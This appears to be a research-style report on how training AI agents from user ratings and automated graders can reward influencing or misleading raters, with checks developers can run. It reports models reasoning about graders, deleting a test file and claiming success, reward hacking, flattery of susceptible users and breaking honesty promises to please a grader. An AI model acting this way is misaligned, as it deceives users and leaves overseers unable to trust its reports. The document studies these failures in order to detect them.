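Waiting longer to collect ratings can change which behavior training favors. If users discover 30% of hidden failures within an hour, hiding one earns 0.66 on average in the earlier example, compared with 0.4 for admitting it. If they discover 80% within a week, hiding one earns only 0.26, so ratings collected after a week would favor admitting the failure.

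But this benefit comes from using the work, so a long job doesn't guarantee it. The delay that helps catch hidden failures starts when the agent hands over its work. If an agent works for five hours and the user rates the result a minute after first seeing it, the user has had only that minute to find problems.

If training treats a long job as one episode, the final rating also rewards any progress report that lowered the user's hopes, like the remark that discouraged the woman writing a grant application. Rewarding each edit separately would keep that incentive hidden from the model.

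Judging finished jobs instead of single edits also gives training less feedback for distinguishing useful actions from useless or misleading ones. A programmer who reacts to 40 edits in a day might judge only two finished jobs, each the result of several hundred actions.

### Other agents that learn from use

Other projects in 2026 used different signals. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a shopping assistant on logs from a real online store. They began with sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent ranked the available products and received a higher reward the higher it placed the one the customer had bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

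The team then trained the agent on customers' replies. If a customer replied that the shoes were over budget, a copy of the model read that complaint and assessed, word by word, how the agent should have answered. The agent learned to match the copy's judgment without seeing the complaint. This gives the agent much more information than a purchase does. However, the team discarded feedback in which the customer changed the subject or gave up on shopping, so an answer that drives someone away can affect training less than one that provokes a complaint, as with Cursor's broken tool calls.

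A purchase also doesn't show that the customer bought the right thing. If the logged agent talked a customer into more expensive shoes, those shoes became the correct answer in the new agent's training. The new agent gets no reward for persuading that customer, who has already paid, but it learns from the results of the logged agent's persuasion.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually kept. A programmer may accept the model's suggestion, change it or write something else. Once they move on, the system takes whatever code they have left in that place, has another model trim it to a suitable length, and trains the first model to suggest it. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

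Dong and colleagues rely on programmers having a reason to correct their code, because they are responsible for it. That makes their feedback harder to influence than a thumbs-up. But if a programmer accepts a plausible mistake without noticing it, the mistake becomes a training example. The acceptance rate can't reveal this, because it counts the same quick judgments that let the mistake through.

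The third project, *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied small assistants that people might run on their own machines. The researchers built 3,800 training tasks in office work and AI research, many of which share skills or files. After each task, a simulated user gives one score and one comment. One attempt offers little to learn from, so the assistant later retries the task in saved copies of the workspace and scores those retries itself, using the user's feedback as a guide. This gets more out of each piece of feedback, but if the first attempt misled the user, the mistaken feedback will also guide the scoring of the retries. To prevent one simple kind of reward hacking, any submission without the required files gets a score of zero.

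| Agent | What it learns from | Whether the same people return |
|---|---|---|
| Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Users' reactions to its edits, mostly within an hour | Yes, often to a newer version |
| Shopping assistant (Zhang and colleagues) | Purchases and customers' next messages, from logs | They can, and the agent reads a profile and memory of past shopping |
| Code completion (Dong and colleagues) | Code that programmers finally keep | Yes, many times in a working session |
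| Office and research assistants (Tan and colleagues) | One score and comment per finished task | Only simulated users, who follow a rubric written for each task |

As described, none of these methods credits an action for a better rating on a later task, so any incentive to change users over time is hidden. The projects also did not measure whether their users' standards had changed.

The incentive would return most easily in a personal assistant. With a single user, p is 1, and no other users dilute the effect. Tan and colleagues also compare learning methods by their average score over the whole stream of tasks. Their simulated user applies fixed rubrics, so an assistant can't raise that average by lowering the user's standards. A developer who ran the same comparison with real people could end up choosing the method that made its users easiest to please.

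### Graders in place of people

Much agent training involves no users. The developer builds practice tasks, and a grader scores the results by running tests or applying a rubric to the agent's work.

A grader with frozen weights can't become more generous if it starts a new session for each piece of work, so *d* in the flattery formula is 0, as with a fixed reward model. But if it reads ten pieces in one session, the first can affect how it judges the tenth. Retraining the grader on new human judgments also exposes it to any change in how the human raters judge.

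A frozen grader can still give a good score to bad work. Even a simple grading program can reward the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into absurdly small functions because the reward included a measure of complexity. A language-model grader can also respond to how an agent describes its work. If it reads the summary and not the files, it is in the same position as the woman with the merged customer lists, and an agent that learns to get good scores from it may later write her the same kind of summary.

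### Reasoning about the grader

A model can have an incentive to mislead a grader without knowing that the grader exists. But recent models do sometimes represent the grader, and Anthropic tracked this through 2026 in its system cards, the long reports it publishes with its models.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that, in rare cases, the model's internal activity during training suggested reasoning about being graded that never appeared in its text. In one case, the model broke an instruction and labeled its work as though it had complied. In another, it removed a test file and reported success without mentioning the removal, and about 10% of the tokens showed signs of reasoning about a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether that reasoning affected what the model did.

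In May, Anthropic reported that early versions of Opus 4.8 had openly speculated about what a grader might check, even in tasks that didn't mention a grader. The company found this concerning because it implied that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It saw no clear examples of this behavior in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

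The most detailed study is in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic grouped its coding environments by whether the risk of the model exploiting a grader was high or low. Hidden awareness of grading was common in some environments and more frequent in the high-risk group. Usually the model seemed only to notice that a grader existed. Sometimes it seemed to be considering how to satisfy the grader, almost always in high-risk environments. Both became more common in those environments during training. Digital Applied (2026) reads the published charts as showing some hidden awareness in about 24% of high-risk episodes, including 6% where the model was exploiting it, and in about 3% of real use.

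To test whether this awareness mattered, Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of being graded. In its messages to users, the model then became less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell. The content of its solutions didn't seem to change much, although Anthropic didn't measure this precisely.

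These habits are mild, but they could raise a person's rating without improving the work. A user who can't check a program may be reassured to read that the agent followed every instruction. So training against an automated grader may teach a form of immediate influence on people who played no part in the training. Awareness can't fully explain the habits. When Anthropic made the training prompts look more like real use, the habits became less common but awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have encouraged them.

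Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one it released. It found no serious increase in misbehavior when it weakened the model's awareness, but it didn't directly test whether such awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit success criteria in general.

In September, Anthropic reported that during training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned its grader more often in agentic coding than in environments meant to teach good conduct, and about as often as Claude Opus 5 did on matched coding tasks. Anthropic also found that some computer-use environments had mistakenly rewarded an unwanted behavior, and that related reward hacking had spread to other environments. It removed the affected environments from later runs. A faulty reward is enough to cause such behavior, even if the model doesn't know who is grading it.

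### The grader's wishes against the user's

A model that does what its users want usually behaves the same way as one that does what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents might imply that users prefer one programming style and the grader another, while the other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If both copies then follow the style they associate with the grader, their beliefs about the grader are driving their behavior. The researchers used training instead of the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognize such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

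The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's preference changed comparatively little across versions. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders' wishes in particular.

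Another test put the model in a position where it could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader's in each case. When the later version had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the earlier version, so an evaluator who looked only at those results would have concluded that training had improved the model.

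Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to reward hack had a similar effect. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The model showed the 33-point shift even before it was trained to cheat for the experiment.

The o3 results come from versions without the safety training a released product would have, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Neither experiment measures influence, since a model that writes in the grader's preferred style isn't misleading the grader. The danger is greater when the grader can't see the work properly, because a model that pursues approval then has an incentive to make the work look good.

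In a product that trains a model on its users' reactions, the user is also the grader, so the model can't side with one against the other. But what users approve of when they read the summary can still conflict with what they would want if they had seen the work. Højmark and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure what a model would do in that case.

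## How to check a pipeline for the incentive

A developer can begin with the pipeline's documents, which take little effort to read and show where an incentive to influence raters could exist. Data from users and raters can then show whether the model is influencing people. Finding out whether training caused the influence usually takes an experiment.

### List every signal

The developer should list every signal that becomes reward or helps decide which version to release. For an invented chatbot that writes code and makes bookings, the list might look like this:

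| Signal | Who or what gives it | What they see | Same person again? | What it can credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Paid annotators | Both replies and the full tool log | Seldom | One reply |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users | The reply only | Often | One reply |
| Test results | A program | The finished code | No person involved | Every step of the task |
| Return within a week | Users | Whatever they experienced that week | Yes | A whole version of the model |

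Thumbs ratings can't reward a reply for changing a user's later ratings, but they can reward a false booking confirmation, because users don't see the log. The return rate can reward both kinds of influence. It is also the easiest signal to leave off the list, since no training step uses it.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a signal of this kind at Meta. A classifier reads a conversation and a candidate model's next reply, then predicts whether the user will start another session within six hours after this one ends. The team averages the predictions over 4,832 fixed conversations and uses past A/B tests to convert the difference between two model versions' averages into an expected change in engagement. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the converted score never predicted a significant rise where the live test found a significant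 fall, or the reverse. The raw classifier score made that mistake 31 times.

The team uses the converted score to choose among saved versions of a model and to tune system prompts, although the classifier isn't a training objective. It then uses seven-day A/B tests as the evidence for a release. A list of training rewards would omit both the score and the tests. However accurate the score is, it can't distinguish people who return because the chatbot helped them from people who have come to depend on it.

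The list should include each signal's weight and any feedback the pipeline discards. Cursor's agent learned to make broken tool calls because the pipeline discarded the examples that contained them.

### Show the work to other people

The next check is to give conversations that users have rated to fresh raters, along with the full record of what the model did. If the fresh raters approve of far fewer, the record may have revealed a failure, or the user may have enjoyed some flattery that does nothing for a stranger. The user may also have known something that the fresh raters didn't. A third group, who see only what the user saw, helps to separate these explanations. In two invented cases:

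| Who rates the conversations | Approval, case A | Approval, case B |
|---|---|---|
| The users | 80% | 80% |
| Fresh raters who see what the user saw | 78% | 52% |
| Fresh raters who see the full record | 50% | 50% |

In case A, approval falls only when raters see the record, so the model is probably hiding failures. In case B, approval depends on whether the rater is the user. The model may be flattering the user, or the user may know something other raters don't. To tell which, the developer should look at replies whose claims somebody can check.

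In a related comparison, *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked AI code-review tools by what developers did with the tools' suggestions on more than 500,000 proposed code changes, and separately by expert judgments of 50 changes. The two rankings were similar on precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that were good (a correlation of 0.69), but unrelated on F1, which also counts the problems a tool missed (−0.05).

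A tool that the experts rate well and developers rate badly may be finding real problems that developers ignore. Influence would produce the opposite pattern, with developers accepting suggestions that experts reject. That pattern would still be weak evidence of influence here, because each code repository used only one tool, so developers never judged different tools on the same changes. A check for influence should have both groups rate the same items.

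### Compare approval with correctness during training

A developer can also measure approval and correctness at several points in a training run. Liang and colleagues did this for their shopping chatbots, using simulated customers. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

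As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and the purchase score fell. A Llama 2 model trained with reinforcement learning finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a purchase score of −0.71. With direct preference optimization, the figures were 0.95 and −0.51. A model trained with reinforcement learning on ratings given after simulated outcomes served customers best of the three, with a purchase score of 0.18, but had the lowest satisfaction, at 0.41.

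A widening gap shows that the reward favors something other than correctness. But the gap alone doesn't show whether people make the same error as the reward model, which is another reason to bring in fresh raters.

Approval and correctness can also rise together while the model gets better at misleading people. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and approval from 75% to 88%. If users approved of 90% of right answers before and 95% after, their approval of wrong answers must have risen from 40% to 60%. The developer therefore has to track approval of wrong answers separately.

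Measuring correctness on real requests takes some work. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, built a benchmark from 132 requests that Meta's developers had typed to a coding assistant. They removed the code change that had followed each request, gave the request to a new agent, and ran tests that failed without the change, so a cheerful summary from the agent could not raise its score. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks.

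The benchmark leaves out requests whose answers tests can't check, such as explaining code, where a persuasive answer may matter most. Every task also comes from a single exchange that led to an accepted change, so the benchmark includes no work that a developer gave up on. A company would still need to count how often its agent attempts an edit at all, as Cursor did.

### Ask again once people know the result

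Asking users a second time can reveal influence they couldn't notice at first. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 people, who each tried one of their two finished shopping chatbots. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten scenarios. Participants chose questions from a short menu, read the chatbot's answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

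The first ratings of the two models differed by 0.05 on a five-point scale, which is well within chance given a standard error of about 0.14. A developer who had collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. In the second ratings, the model trained with simulated outcomes was rated 1.06 points higher, a difference of more than five standard errors. People's purchases scored 0.43 on average with that model, compared with −0.16 with the one trained on immediate ratings.

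"Later" in this experiment meant a few minutes, since half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of learning one fact about a product. Months of use might reveal other problems.

A second rating can also miss problems that people never find out about. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A model trained with simulated outcomes said that the only suitable one cost $950, although another cost $770. The customer bought the expensive one, which did have adjustable racks, so checking that requirement would not reveal the problem. A developer who asks for a second rating should also tell people about the alternatives.

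### Ratings of Claude before and after acting

Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment covers real conversations with more at stake. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Most transcripts can't show disempowerment directly, so the team mainly measured the potential for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

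Over 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is an easy test to pass. On a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the human answered "severe".

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the 563,612 rated conversations. According to Anthropic, users rated potentially disempowering exchanges above that average in the moment. After acting on them, they rated them below it, unless they had adopted a false belief. The team looked for signs in the text that users had acted, such as a user saying they had sent a message Claude drafted. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

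The reversal is plausible, but the data are weaker than those from the shopping experiment. Nobody rated the same advice twice, so the comparison is between different conversations. The signs of harm also often included regret, so the method partly selected for unhappy users. Someone who sent a drafted message and was delighted with the result would probably not have been counted.

Timing could also explain some of the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and these conversations became more common over the same period. Comparing each conversation with others from the same month would be fairer.

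A company could run the stronger test by choosing rated conversations at random, contacting those users a month later and asking them to rate the same replies again. It would have to include people who had stopped using the product. A fall in ratings would show that users had learned something unwelcome. Steady ratings could mean that the advice was good or that users still believed something false, so somebody should also check the facts.

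### Measure whether standards have changed

To measure lasting influence directly, which none of these checks does, a developer can randomly assign new users to different versions of the model and, after a month, ask them all to rate the same set of replies. If people who used one version rate its style of reply higher than the other users do, that version has changed their standards.

The difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates d in the flattery formula. If individual ratings run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 people per version give an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.1. Detecting a d of 0.01 takes about 14,000 people per version. The test doesn't show whether training rewards the change. That depends on how training assigns credit, which is in the credit column of the list of signals.

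Developers can test raters in the same way by slipping old comparisons into new batches. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for drift within a working session and over months, and for different raters changing at the same time. Drift is weaker evidence of influence if it disappears after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions. Repeating identical comparisons rules out the topic and the model version as explanations.

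### Why a random sample can miss the problem

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a model's influence and have 2% of the conversations. If 80% of their conversations go wrong and nobody else's do, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%. A random sample of 100 conversations then has about a 20% chance (0.984^100) of containing no bad ones, and it takes 186 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But a sample of 100 conversations with susceptible users should contain about 80 bad ones.

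A bigger random sample doesn't solve this by itself. Among 10,000 conversations, the developer would find about 160 bad ones, the same number as from a model that fails with everybody 1.6% of the time. The developer can distinguish the two models only by breaking the results down by group. Similarly, standard sycophancy tests missed the policies that targeted 2% of simulated users because the tests contained no users who seemed susceptible.

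The developer won't have a list of susceptible users, but a rough guess at who they are helps. Suppose a cue, such as a user writing that they trust the chatbot completely, picks out 80% of susceptible users and 10% of the rest. About 14% of the users it picks out are susceptible, so about 11 of every 100 conversations with these users should be bad, seven times as many as in a random sample.

The policy may respond to a cue that the developer hasn't thought of. To search for such cues, the developer can send the model the same message with different user descriptions attached and see which descriptions change the answer.

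Real rates are often lower than in this example. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, so a developer would need to read nearly 4,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Rates also rose with signs that the user was vulnerable.

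### Retrain with one part changed

A model may flatter people because of its pre-training documents, so evidence of influence doesn't show that the ratings caused it. To find out whether they did, a developer can train several small versions of the model, changing one part of the pipeline in each.

The flattery formula predicts what should happen. Suppose one user rates five replies, and flattery in the first changes its own rating by a and each of the other four by d. The table gives the total reward that training credits to the flattery:

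| What the flattery does | Full pipeline | Credit limited to one reply | New rater for each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers its own rating, raises later ones (a = −0.05, d = 0.1) | +0.35 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Raises only its own rating (a = +0.05, d = 0) | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Raises both (a = +0.05, d = 0.1) | +0.45 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

If flattery increases under the full pipeline but not when credit stops after one reply, training was rewarding lasting influence. If it increases equally in all three versions, training was rewarding immediate influence. If it is common in all three but no more common than before training on ratings, something other than that training caused it.

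A replacement rater who reads the whole conversation also reads the remark that lowered the user's expectations, and it may lower the rater's expectations too. Showing the rater only the latest request and reply avoids this, but may not give them enough context to judge the reply.

Removing memory can make susceptible users harder for the policy to recognize, and it can also stop a summary of the user from carrying the effects of old influence into new rewards. The developer can separate these two effects by hiding the summary from the policy in one version and from the reward model in another.

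Any of these changes may make training worse, and a model that has learned less may flatter less. A fair comparison therefore uses versions that do their tasks equally well, even if one needed longer training. It also needs several runs of each version. In the unit tests for hidden incentives, one short-sighted learner failed in a third of its runs. At that rate, three runs would all pass 30% of the time, and it takes eight runs to bring this below 5%.

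Finding no incentive in a small version of the pipeline is weaker evidence than finding one, because a small model may never try to influence its raters. To address this, the developer can start with a model that already flatters in 5% of its replies and see whether training makes flattery more or less common. If the experiment uses simulated raters whose standards reset after every conversation, it also can't detect a reward for changing a rater's standards over a month.

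The developer also has to define the suspect behavior carefully. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, a tired, hungry user with a report due asked Claude to "just decide for me". Two replies gave much the same advice, to eat and then return to the report. The grader classed the more commanding reply as disempowering, but the reward model scored it at 0.838, compared with −0.139 for the reply that left the decision to the user. Many people would reasonably prefer the more commanding reply here, so a drop in such replies wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had stopped influencing people improperly.

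### What outsiders can't check

Companies seldom publish enough to fill in the list of signals. A company may disclose that it trains on user feedback but not how much weight it gives that feedback, which replies it credits, or what measure it uses to choose between versions. Li and colleagues explain their engagement score in unusual detail, but they withhold internal identifiers, so readers can't tell which released models the score helped to choose.

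Preference datasets have similar gaps. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they often include the time of each judgment but don't reliably identify the rater. They usually omit what the rater had seen before, and often omit how the company assigned the work. An outsider can look for drift in the judgments over the months but may be unable to tell whether raters changed their minds or new raters replaced them.

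Jha and colleagues can't release their benchmark because it contains Meta's source code. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts they used to classify conversations, so other companies can repeat the study on their own users' conversations, but people without access to such conversations can't.

Outsiders can still test the finished product. They can send it matched messages from different kinds of user, or recruit volunteers, assign them to different chatbots for a month and have them all rate the same replies. The volunteer study could show that a chatbot changes people's standards, but not whether training rewarded the change or whether the next version will have a stronger incentive to cause it. To learn that, outsiders need the developer's list of signals and confirmation from someone with access to the pipeline that the list is complete.
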